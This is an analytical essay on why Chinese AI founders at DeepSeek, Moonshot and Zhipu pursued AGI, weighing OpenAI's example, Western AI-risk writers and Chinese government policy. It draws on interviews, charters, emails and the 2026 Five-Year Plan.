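The Chinese founders followed OpenAI most closely in technical method. They copied much less of its organisation, and they adopted its goal of building AGI without most of the promises that OpenAI had attached to it. A company could copy one of these without the others. It might train large language models because OpenAI had shown that they work, yet have no interest in AGI, or it might call itself an AGI company to attract attention while doing little research.

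### The method

Liang was open about following OpenAI. In 2023 he told Yu that OpenAI was leading the way and that language models were all built on published papers and code, so both big companies and start-ups would have their own by the following year. He said a company could replicate an existing model cheaply, in a few training runs, but that research cost far more because it required many experiments. DeepSeek planned to do both, replicating GPT-4 while studying what he called its mysteries. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March without explaining its design or training data, so even replicating it would take some research.

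A year later Liang made his best-known remark about the company, "OpenAI不是神" ("OpenAI is not a god"). He was defending scaling, though the remark sounds like defiance when quoted alone. In the interview, which ChinaTalk translates, Yu had just said that OpenAI's latest release wasn't GPT-5 and that many people were starting to doubt scaling laws. Liang answered that he was fairly optimistic and that OpenAI wouldn't necessarily always be in front, so a delay there need not mean that scaling had stopped working. He also said OpenAI owed its success partly to historical coincidences.

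Yang gave OpenAI more credit, telling Overseas Unicorn in an interview translated by ChinaTalk that much of its advantage came from foresight, because by 2018 it had committed to what it believed was the right path. He thought matching GPT-4's benchmark scores would be very easy but matching its real performance would be hard, and that Google's difficulties showed money wasn't enough. To surpass OpenAI, he said, a company had to anticipate GPT-5 and GPT-6 and lay the foundations early.

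Yang also looked for things OpenAI did badly. He said its image generator, DALL-E 3, was at least a generation behind Midjourney, and that ChatGPT hardly adapted to the person using it. Moonshot's early work on long context was meant to fix the second problem. He said the head of an AGI company needs their own technical judgement and can't just repeat what others have already proved.

Zhipu followed OpenAI in building much larger models, though it first trained them differently. Tang's team set out to "follow GPT-3" with Wu Dao, but its GLM models learned by filling gaps in a text, unlike GPT models. TechNode (2025) counts Zhipu among the first Chinese companies to develop a language model framework not based on GPT.

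### The organisation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founding statement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), describes research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a company that could take investment, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It called this company "capped-profit" because investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit always controlled the company, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Such a corporation must advance its stated mission and consider everyone its work affects.

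DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu didn't copy these legal arrangements. No nonprofit controls them, and their investors' returns have no cap.

In practice, DeepSeek was the most like early OpenAI, because High-Flyer paid for research without demanding a product. Liang himself told Yu that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work, then added that OpenAI's early investors hadn't thought about returns either. This is right about the donors of 2015, who couldn't earn a return from a nonprofit, but less accurate for the investors of 2019, who could earn a capped return. Still, the comparison shows that Liang knew something of OpenAI's early history and used it to justify his own choice.

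In 2024 Yu told Liang that DeepSeek had an idealism reminiscent of OpenAI's early days, and asked whether it would stop releasing its models openly, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done. He said it would not. He thought keeping a model closed gave only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up by doing so.

Two years later, an investor asked Liang whether DeepSeek could learn from an earlier organisation. He replied that it had "no model to imitate" and decided each step by "seeking truth from facts", a familiar Communist Party slogan (Momentum Works, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, 2026). His reply is weak evidence that DeepSeek copied no one, since most founders would like to seem original.

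The longer Chinese version of the unconfirmed transcript, on the financial site Gelonghui, contains better evidence. In it Liang says that about twenty years earlier, the manager he most admired was Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric. Liang now thinks most of what Welch taught is probably wrong, but still agrees with him that a company's vision matters most. Welch was unfashionable to credit in front of AI investors, so Liang had little to gain from naming him. Liang's belief in running a company through a shared purpose therefore seems to predate OpenAI, though he can't have got the aim of building AGI from Welch.

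Liang also told the investors that a company needs some mechanism to limit its own gains. He didn't mention that OpenAI had one in its profit cap, and used OpenAI as his example of a company without restraint, saying it had believed from the start that it could monopolise the world. DeepSeek restrains itself through low prices and open models. Unlike a legal cap, these policies are easy to reverse, and DeepSeek decided to raise its prices that summer.

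Moonshot was a conventional start-up with venture investors. Yang took OpenAI's idealism as a model but paired it with ByteDance's approach to business, because he thought a company that ignored commercial value would struggle to make a great product. He also wanted to keep Moonshot small, because he expected later models to improve themselves, so building AGI wouldn't take many people.

Zhipu's organisation draws the least on OpenAI's. It grew out of a university laboratory and was selling to business and state customers before ChatGPT existed.

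### The charter and the founders' words

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence". Its 2018 charter centers on AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The programmer Simon Willison found that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings used "digital intelligence" until 2021 and then switched to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is also the more modest translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

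High-Flyer's announcement of April 2023 is the closest match to OpenAI's charter because it combined AGI with a promise to benefit all of humanity. The combination could well come from OpenAI. But "benefiting humanity" is also a stock phrase in Chinese official and company language, so the match is weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than it appears in English.

The founders' definitions of AGI are further from the charter. OpenAI's standard is economic, while Liang was interested in how human thought works in 2023. He came closer to OpenAI's standard in 2026, when he talked about a model that could replace an employee. Yang gave no definition in his main interviews of 2024. Zhang Peng's average-human standard is lower than OpenAI's, and Tang's test, discovering something like relativity, is higher. Eddie Wu came closest to the charter, because he measured AGI by the share of human work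 it could do.

The charter also contains promises about safety, which stem from the worries about AI risk that helped lead to OpenAI's founding. In the most unusual one, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Chinese founders' main interviews and letters contain no such promise.

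In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek would gladly help its competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, reproduce its models. But he attaches no safety condition to the offer and doesn't propose to stop competing. Tang's letter is even further from the charter, under which OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. Tang tells his staff that anything short of the summit is failure.

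Liang took the opposite position from OpenAI on openness and promised to keep publishing. In its charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. According to Willison, it also dropped a line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities from its mission statement in 2018. Liang shared the concern in the charter that a few companies might control AI, but not the concern that publishing could be dangerous. Yang's worry about concentrated control also matches the charter.

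Zhipu's slogan about making machines think like humans is unlike OpenAI's charter. It describes a scientific ambition but not who should benefit from it.

OpenAI has since changed its emphasis. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity but uses the term AGI only once more and leaves out the promise to stop competing. He writes instead that OpenAI may sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects on safety before it goes further. He also calls OpenAI's early fear of releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" and says the goal is to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. Liang had expressed a similar hope three years earlier, so he can't have taken it from this document.

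### OpenAI's five levels

Of the Chinese AI companies, Zhipu has borrowed most directly from OpenAI's description of AGI. At a technology fair in 2025, its chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, presented OpenAI's five-level scale of progress toward AGI. TechNode reports that Zhipu "aligns with this roadmap". Although the article dates the scale to 2023, the scale became public only in July 2024, too late to explain why Zhipu began pursuing AGI.

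The table sets OpenAI's scale beside the five-level path that Zhang Peng described later.

| Level | OpenAI | Zhang Peng |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, which hold a conversation | Compressing knowledge |
| 2 | Reasoners, which solve problems | Reasoning |
| 3 | Agents, which take actions | Self-learning |
| 4 | Innovators, which help to invent things | Rudimentary consciousness |
| 5 | Organisations, where AI does the work of a whole organisation | Full consciousness |

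Only the second level is clearly the same. OpenAI ranks systems by the work they can do, while Zhang Peng ranks them by the kind of mind they have. He may have borrowed the idea of a five-level scale, but ending it with consciousness fits Tang's older interests much better than OpenAI's. It isn't clear whether Zhipu changed its roadmap between the two statements or its executives describe it differently.

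Liang's staircase also has five steps, and the first two, chain of thought and agents, match OpenAI's second and third levels. But Liang was speaking in May 2026, after the whole industry had moved from chain of thought to agents, so he could have described those steps without having seen OpenAI's scale. His third step, continual learning, isn't on that scale.

### The "Way to AGI" wiki

Outside the companies, the word "AGI" spread in China partly as a sign of admiration for Silicon Valley. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* is a study of Way to AGI, a website that Chinese AI enthusiasts have run together since April 2023. Its front page had received 4.5 million views, more than twice as many as Wikipedia's article on AGI over the same period.

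Qian found plenty of interest in American technology companies but very little in AGI:

- The site ranks 26 "AI leaders". Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman are at the top, and the highest-placed person based in China, Robin Li, is ninth.
- The site displays a quotation from each leader, and only two of the 26 discuss AGI. Liang's is about open source.
- Of 129 recommended foreign sources, three focus explicitly on AGI.
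- Among hundreds of documents, only two articles deal with AGI as a concept, and the same person wrote both.

Most of the site teaches beginners to use ChatGPT, build simple chatbots and earn money from them. Qian concludes that for these hobbyists, AGI represents the glamour of Western technology and a wish for quick money.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The list of 129 sources can't show that members prefer foreign sources to Chinese ones, because it includes only foreign sources. At least 23 of the 26 leaders had appeared in TIME's annual AI lists, which suggests that whoever compiled the ranking relied on an American magazine. Qian also had the AI model Claude sort the sources initially and then checked some of the results.

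The study offers little direct evidence about the founders, who had worked with AI for years before the site existed. The site's members include product managers, graphic designers and former estate agents looking for new work. But the study shows that after early 2023 someone in China could use the word "AGI" without having thought about it much, so the word alone is poor evidence of a founder's beliefs. The hobbyists' imitation was shallow, since they adopted the label and ignored the subject, whereas Liang, Yang and Tang have all discussed at length what current models lack and how to supply it.

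### Imitation or the same evidence?

The timing seems to suggest that DeepSeek and Moonshot were imitating OpenAI, but they could also have been responding to the same evidence about large models. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, DeepSeek began hiring within weeks, and both companies existed by the following summer. GPT-3 had already given every capable laboratory a reason to build larger models, whatever it thought of OpenAI, and ChatGPT then showed that the public wanted to use them.

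How much a shared feature reveals depends on how likely it would be without copying. The comparison is a ratio:

R = P(feature | copied) / P(feature | not copied)

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory copying OpenAI has a 95 percent chance of scaling up language models, and one that has only read the research has an 80 percent chance. R, the ratio of the two chances, is then about 1.2, so scaling is almost no evidence of copying. If an imitator has a 30 percent chance of promising to stop competing and any other laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance, R is 300, so finding such a promise would be very strong evidence of copying. Its absence would be only slight evidence against copying (0.7 / 0.999, or about 0.7), because most imitators would leave it out too.

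The best evidence that the founders imitated OpenAI would be details that their research didn't require, such as OpenAI's legal structure or unusual wording. They share few such details with OpenAI. The main candidates are High-Flyer's promise to benefit humanity and Zhipu's use of the five levels, and neither is decisive.

OpenAI changed course in September 2024 with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek both presented reasoning models that November. The short gap suggests that they were following OpenAI's method closely, although Yang had already talked in February about spending much more computation on models' own output. However, DeepSeek kept releasing its models openly after OpenAI had largely stopped, and Moonshot began doing so in 2025.

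Shared evidence can't fully explain the aim either. GPT-3 was a reason to expect more from larger models, but it didn't show that a company should exist to build AGI. Baidu had the same evidence, yet Robin Li remained doubtful. The founders who adopted the aim must have had another reason, possibly OpenAI's example or an ambition they already had.

The most useful evidence that a founder was aiming for AGI before ChatGPT would be a document from that time naming it as the goal, such as a business plan, a job advertisement or a letter to investors. For Tang, the public statements of 2021 partly provide this evidence, so OpenAI's example explains Zhipu's method and some of its later vocabulary better than it explains the company's ambition.

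For Liang, the only evidence is a business partner's recollection, quoted in Fortune (2025), of "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models. The partner said Liang couldn't explain his vision beyond wanting to build it and believing it would change the game. OpenAI's charter would have given him a ready-made explanation, so he may have wanted to build large models before he adopted OpenAI's way of talking about them. But the partner was speaking after DeepSeek had become famous, and Liang might have wanted the models for trading.

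OpenAI's influence is clearest in the case of Yang, who says ChatGPT prompted him to start Moonshot. Without ChatGPT, he would probably have kept working on language models at his first company, but he would have had much more trouble raising the money to pursue AGI.

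## Western ideas about AI risk as a source of the aim

Fear of AI was one reason for founding OpenAI, so Chinese founders who followed OpenAI may have adopted an aim that began among people worried about superintelligence. They could have got it from what DeepMind and OpenAI built, without reading those people's warnings. Or they could have read the warnings and either accepted that AGI was possible or tried to answer them.

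### From the early AGI writers to DeepMind

The people who first made AGI a separate subject disagreed about its dangers. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he was editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks. Goertzel spread the term Legg proposed, and Liang and Yang use its English abbreviation, "AGI", in Chinese sentences.

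Goertzel admits in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that a main reason he promoted the field was to attract money and collaborators for his own projects to build AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, conducted the interview. Goertzel helped organise a workshop in Maryland in 2006 and yearly conferences from 2008, where he found that many researchers already had AGI ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations. His connections with China included a research post at Xiamen University as well as the 2013 conference in Beijing.

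Legg was both enthusiastic and afraid. According to TIME's profile, he was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He then estimated a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, and more than twenty years later he had not changed his estimate. Kurzweil is best known as an optimist about AI, so Legg's belief that AGI was coming did not depend on people who warned against it. He went back to university in 2003, wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence", and met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, and Legg later led its work on keeping AGI safe.

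Yudkowsky's main contribution was to introduce Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. A self-taught AI researcher, Yudkowsky was one of the first people to treat superintelligence as a serious danger. He met Hassabis through Legg, who took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for believers in superintelligence, according to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. After Yudkowsky's introduction, Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time, and became DeepMind's first major investor, as Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*.

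DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere. Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel, so he was unlikely to give up after one refusal. But few investors cared about AI in 2010. A second review of the biography, *Book review: The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Thiel agreed to invest partly because the idea was so unpopular.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI and ChatGPT

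According to Metz and colleagues, Elon Musk told Hassabis in about 2012 that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk hadn't thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Google then bought DeepMind for $650 million, which left Musk with no control over the company. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Google's Larry Page about whether AI would destroy humanity, and a few weeks later he had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, which led to the creation of OpenAI.

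Altman was thinking similarly when he wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men had read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that advanced AI could threaten human survival. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. In a November 2015 email, since published by OpenAI, Altman planned for the new organisation's bylaws to require its board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity.

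This is unusually good evidence because it includes what the decision-makers wrote at the time. It also shows that fear was mixed with rivalry, since Altman wanted both to make AI safe and to keep Google from winning.

Fear of AI explains little about why OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT worked. Dario Amodei, who led the work on large language models, had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. But OpenAI also had the transformer, which Google had invented, and $1 billion from Microsoft. DeepMind shared the fears and the aim and had equally deep roots among the early writers, but according to the LessWrong review, it underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

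| Link | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Early writers to DeepMind | Legg's career and Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel | Another investor might have turned up |
| DeepMind and the risk writers to OpenAI | Altman's emails and his later praise of Yudkowsky | Rivalry with Google was also a motive |
| OpenAI to GPT-3 and ChatGPT | OpenAI built both | It relied on Google's design and Microsoft's money |
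| GPT-3 and ChatGPT to the Chinese founders' aim | Yang's account of why he started Moonshot | Tang had the ambition earlier, and Liang was already buying chips |

The evidence for the last link is the weakest. GPT-3 and ChatGPT clearly gave the Chinese founders a method and gave Yang a chance to raise money, but it is much less clear that they made anyone want to build AGI. Even Yang said only that ChatGPT made him realise an organisation for AGI had become possible.

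Even when there is good evidence for every link in a chain like this, the overall conclusion can be doubtful. Suppose each of the four links has a 70 percent chance that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. If the links are independent, the chance that the last event depended on the first is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

The Chinese founders also don't seem to have adopted the Western founders' reasons for pursuing AGI. The founders of DeepMind believed they could protect the world because they understood the risks, and Altman wanted someone other than Google to reach AGI first. Liang gave curiosity as his reason, Tang wanted machines that think like people, and Yang called AGI the only meaningful thing to do. Liang and Yang came closest to Altman's reason when they expressed worry that a few companies or people might control AI. But their remedy was to give models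 away, which does nothing to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

### Did the founders read the warnings?

Chinese readers could have met these ideas early. Bostrom's book appeared in Chinese in 2015 as 超级智能, five years before GPT-3. In March of that year, Robin Li of Baidu interviewed Musk and Bill Gates on stage at the Boao Forum in Hainan, and Gates recommended the book. Li is therefore the Chinese AI leader with the best-documented early exposure to Bostrom's argument that superintelligence might be possible and dangerous. He is also the clearest doubter among those leaders, so hearing the argument was evidently not enough to make someone want to build superintelligence.

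A founder who accepted all of Bostrom's argument would have had good reason not to start a company like DeepSeek, which is private and gives its models to anyone. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) describes Bostrom as arguing that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small group of approved researchers. A founder could still have taken from Bostrom's book only the claim that superintelligence was possible, but when Liang and Yang explain how they came to their work, they talk about AlexNet, Google, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, not Bostrom.

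Some Chinese engineers read LessWrong, the AI risk writers' forum that Yudkowsky founded. In *Topology of "China AI"*, the writer Afra Wang interviews H, an engineer who debates there and leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. H said that after ChatGPT came out, he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, because he found nothing original there. He said he then spent countless hours on LessWrong.

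H remembers arguments from that time about what the transformer really represents. He said that people in his position were thrilled by the technology and did not yet feel today's "AI doom anxiety". So ChatGPT led him to a community built around the dangers of AI, but he went mainly to understand how AI works. Founders may have done the same, but one anonymous engineer's account is not enough to establish that.

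H also doubted that many people in Chinese AI believed in superintelligence. He thought Liang was perhaps the only person in the industry truly committed to AGI, and he attributed this to Liang's technical conviction that AGI has to be "sparse". The human brain learns and reasons on very little energy, and H said Liang thinks an AGI as efficient as a person must also use only a small part of itself at a time. DeepSeek's models do this through a mixture of experts. H didn't say how he knew what Liang thinks. If he was right, though, Liang's belief in AGI came from engineering, and the ideas discussed on LessWrong have had little effect on other Chinese founders.

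In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Chinese scientists Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua signed it. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the "Believer" argues that such concern implies belief in AGI, because nobody fears a machine they think is impossible. That is reasonable, but Zeng doesn't share the founders' method, because he thinks AGI has to copy the structure of the brain. The statement also came half a year after ChatGPT, too late to be the source of an aim that Tang already had in 2021.

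### DeepSeek and Moonshot on danger

Liang has said almost nothing in public about the dangers of AGI. DeepSeek's mission statement does not mention safety, and the subject did not come up in the four-hour investor meeting of 2026. ChinaTalk suggests that he may worry less about the consequences of a race, and that a company that is behind has an interest in believing the race is far from over.

The audience explains part of this silence. The investors asked most often about training models on Chinese chips, which affected their money more directly than the risk of an AI catastrophe did. But before their questions, Liang had talked for two and a half hours and described AI that builds its own successor. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared this step most, because people could lose control of a system that keeps improving itself. Liang treated it as a way to get more research done. If he had absorbed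 their arguments, this was the natural place to mention them, even if only to disagree.

Chen Deli, one of his researchers, has been gloomier. He told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society, Reuters reported. He expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years and to take over most of the remaining work within ten to twenty, and he thought technology companies would then have to act as "defenders". He was worried about the effects of AI that does what its makers want, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about AI that does something else.

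Yang has come closest to answering the people who want to stop AGI development. At the AGI-Next conference in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's summary, he quoted a conversation in which he asked his own chatbot, Kimi, why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

The remark shows that Yang knows the argument for stopping, but he replied only to its most extreme form, which is to give up AGI for ever. Someone could instead want developers to go slower, or to prove that a system is safe before they release it. Yang's reply fits *The Beginning of Infinity*, the David Deutsch book he was reading in 2025. Deutsch attacks the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid anything not known to be safe. He argues that a society which stops creating knowledge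 will sooner or later meet a problem it can't solve. If Yang took his view of risk from a Western writer, it is more likely to have been Deutsch than Bostrom.

### Zhipu's safety promises

Tang has said more about safety than Liang or Yang. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that Zhipu was "conducting AGI-related research around superintelligence and superalignment" and that it aimed to lead the world. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's term for controlling superintelligence, and Tang adopted it as part of a plan to build superintelligence. At AGI-Next he said machines should learn to explain why they produced something and what their goals are. Safety researchers want this too, because a system that could report its goals truthfully would be much easier to control, but Tang presented it as a step towards self-awareness.

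In May 2024 Zhipu became the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to define which severe risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. They also promised to publish a framework for doing this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

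This goes further than anything Liang or Yang has promised. It partly resembles the pledge in OpenAI's charter to stop competing, but the trigger is danger rather than a rival's lead. It is also the clearest evidence about Zhang Peng, who ran the company when it signed. But the commitments were voluntary, and signing them put a Chinese start-up on the same list as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, does not include Zhipu among the twelve companies whose published frameworks it compares.

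Tang's letter of July 2026 lists safety beside the three peaks as an area for investment. All three peaks need safety work, especially the system that is meant to rewrite its own code inside a secure environment. Writers on AI risk have long disagreed about whether such an environment could contain a system more capable than the people who built it. Tang treats safety as another difficult engineering problem to solve in pursuing the peaks, while Bostrom would treat it as a possible reason not to pursue them.

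The letter also cites a Google report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which gives the only clear textual link between one of the founders and the early writers. The report sets AGI at the level of the median human and places both AGI and ASI on a scale that Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, worked out in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test and μ is an environment, anything from a simple game to a whole world. V(π, μ) is the reward the system can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and environments with shorter programs count for more. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. A system that plays chess perfectly but can do nothing else scores badly, because chess is only one term in the sum.

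Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The report uses it as an ideal, to show that intelligence is a continuum with a theoretical maximum. Tang's ideas about what lies beyond AGI therefore come partly, though indirectly, from the man who suggested the term in 2002. But Tang cited the report five years after publicly predicting that machines would overtake people at most cognitive tasks, so the citation is evidence of his recent reading and can't explain how his interest in AGI began.

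### Would they have wanted AGI anyway?

The Chinese founders might still have wanted AGI even if Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had never warned about superintelligence. The best reason to think so is that much of the evidence for powerful AI came from people who did not share these early writers' expectations. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto built AlexNet, which Liang named as the first of the two events that led him to buy chips. Legg told TIME that Hinton thought Legg's 2028 forecast was "pretty crazy" until 2023.

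A Chinese company also understood AlexNet's importance at once. Metz and colleagues report that Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it in 2012. Hinton then held an auction. Baidu outlasted Microsoft and DeepMind, but Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students preferred Google. Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory later found an early version of the scaling laws. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) showed that in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, error falls as a power of the amount of training data. OpenAI's better-known paper on the subject came out in 2020.

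Goertzel thought interest in AGI had been "waiting to happen" before he began organising it, though he told MIRI that nobody can know how the field would have developed without him. Thiel's behaviour seems to support Goertzel's view. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012, partly because AI had become too mainstream for him.

In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players before an audience of 200 million, showing viewers that a machine could master something most researchers had expected to take another ten years. This seems to support the same side of the argument, but DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, got its first large investment through Yudkowsky. GPT-3, Liang's second event, came from a company that Altman says Yudkowsky helped to inspire, so neither result is evidence of what would have happened without the risk writers.

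Altman's accounts of OpenAI's founding are the core of the case that writers on AI risk made a difference. He told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that people were afraid even to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Barchart quotes him as saying "we got very close to not starting OpenAI". He described the decision as close to a coin flip, because AGI sounded crazy and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. Even a small influence can settle a decision that close, and Altman called Yudkowsky's influence critical. Altman may be exaggerating, but his emails from 2015 show that fear of AI was on his mind.

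Without OpenAI, Google would still have had the transformer, but it might have kept using it for search and translation for several more years before anyone spent enough to build something like GPT-3. The Chinese founders would then have had to take that risk themselves, with fewer chips and with investors who, by Liang's account, lacked the confidence to try anything new.

Baidu's history also weakens the claim that good evidence of AI progress is enough to make a company pursue AGI. Baidu bid for AlexNet's inventors, measured scaling three years before OpenAI's paper and had more money than any Chinese start-up, yet it did not become an AGI company, and its chief executive still thought AGI was far away. Such evidence seems to have persuaded people who already wanted something like AGI, or who had seen another company commit to building it.

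Western writers on AI risk probably influenced when the founders acted and what they called their goal more than whether they had one. Tang would very likely have kept trying to make machines think like people, because he was already borrowing from psychology in 2019, though his models would have been smaller and he might never have used the word "superalignment". Liang would probably still have bought chips and looked for a hard problem to use them on. It is less certain that he would have chosen language models, since he credited GPT-3 with showing how much computing power further progress would need.

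Yang's company depended most on the chain that began with Legg and Yudkowsky. Without that chain, he would still have had his interest in language models, which he dates to 2017. But he believed he had about a month in early 2023 to raise money from investors for an AGI company, and ChatGPT had created that opportunity.

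## Government policy, investors and recruitment as explanations

The Chinese government used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a national plan in 2017, two years before Zhipu existed and six years before DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the founders could have taken the aim of building AGI from the state. They could also have adopted it to attract money and researchers. If either explanation is right, what they said about AGI should have followed what officials or investors wanted to hear at the time.

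### Official uses of the term, 2017 to 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its plan for "new generation" AI in July 2017, the year after AlphaGo's victory. Chan finds the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in it once, in a line on research into "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of the subject, which was one of many research topics in the plan. The plan's headline goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Skeptic says the government's "AI megaproject" of the time spent only $300 million across dozens of small projects.

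The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The official readout stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before. A couple of months later the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained the term in an article contrasting specialised AI, which does one task with one set of algorithms, with general AI, which can do many. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both conclude that the leaders meant general-purpose AI, not AGI.

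The passage Chan translates, however, equates general AI with "strong AI", a common name for machines with human-like intelligence. It describes a system that generalises 像人一样 ("like a person") and solves new problems creatively. Zhang Peng's standard for AGI, the level of an average human, is not much higher. The article gives no sign that the leaders were thinking of superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out that they had human-level AI in mind.

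The bureaucracy's response was small. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made general AI a focus of a funding round, along with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. ChinaTalk reports that the round's projects were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs by 2025. High-Flyer had about ten times as many in 2021.

Beijing's city government published measures on general AI in May 2023. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the city planned to pool computing power from several clouds, create open training datasets, and apply AI in medicine, finance, government and self-driving cars. It also promised to look for new paths to general AI through robotics and brain-inspired research. The Jamestown Foundation considers the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable.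 Chan thinks they hardly differ from support for AI of any kind. Most of the measures fit Chan's reading, but the search for new paths doesn't, because it implies a goal that existing models hadn't reached.

The national "AI+" initiative of August 2025 did not use the term AGI, according to Chan. The State Council's main targets are for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xi Jinping had not mentioned AGI either when he spoke to a Politburo study session on AI that April.

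### The wording of the 2026 Five-Year Plan

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Five-year plans influence budgets and officials' incentives for years, so a phrase in a plan matters more than the same phrase in a city's measures.

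The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the relevant sentence in Chinese. In it, the government encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and says it will 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The next sentence is about developing 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", alongside industry-specific models.

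The plan seems to distinguish AGI from general-purpose large models, though somewhat less explicitly than Qian argues. The drafters contrasted only general-purpose and industry-specific models, and they defined none of these terms. But they used two different terms in neighbouring sentences, and they wrote of exploring paths to general AI, which suggests that it didn't exist yet. General-purpose large models were already in use all over China. The weak meaning, AI that is useful for many tasks, therefore fits badly. The drafters may have meant human-level AI, or just something more general than the models of 2026.

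*15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (Trivium China, 2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the Chinese phrase for AGI, which was also used in 2017, meant something weaker then. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) is more cautious. It counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan, most of them about applying it, and notes that the phrase "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor confidence in any one method.

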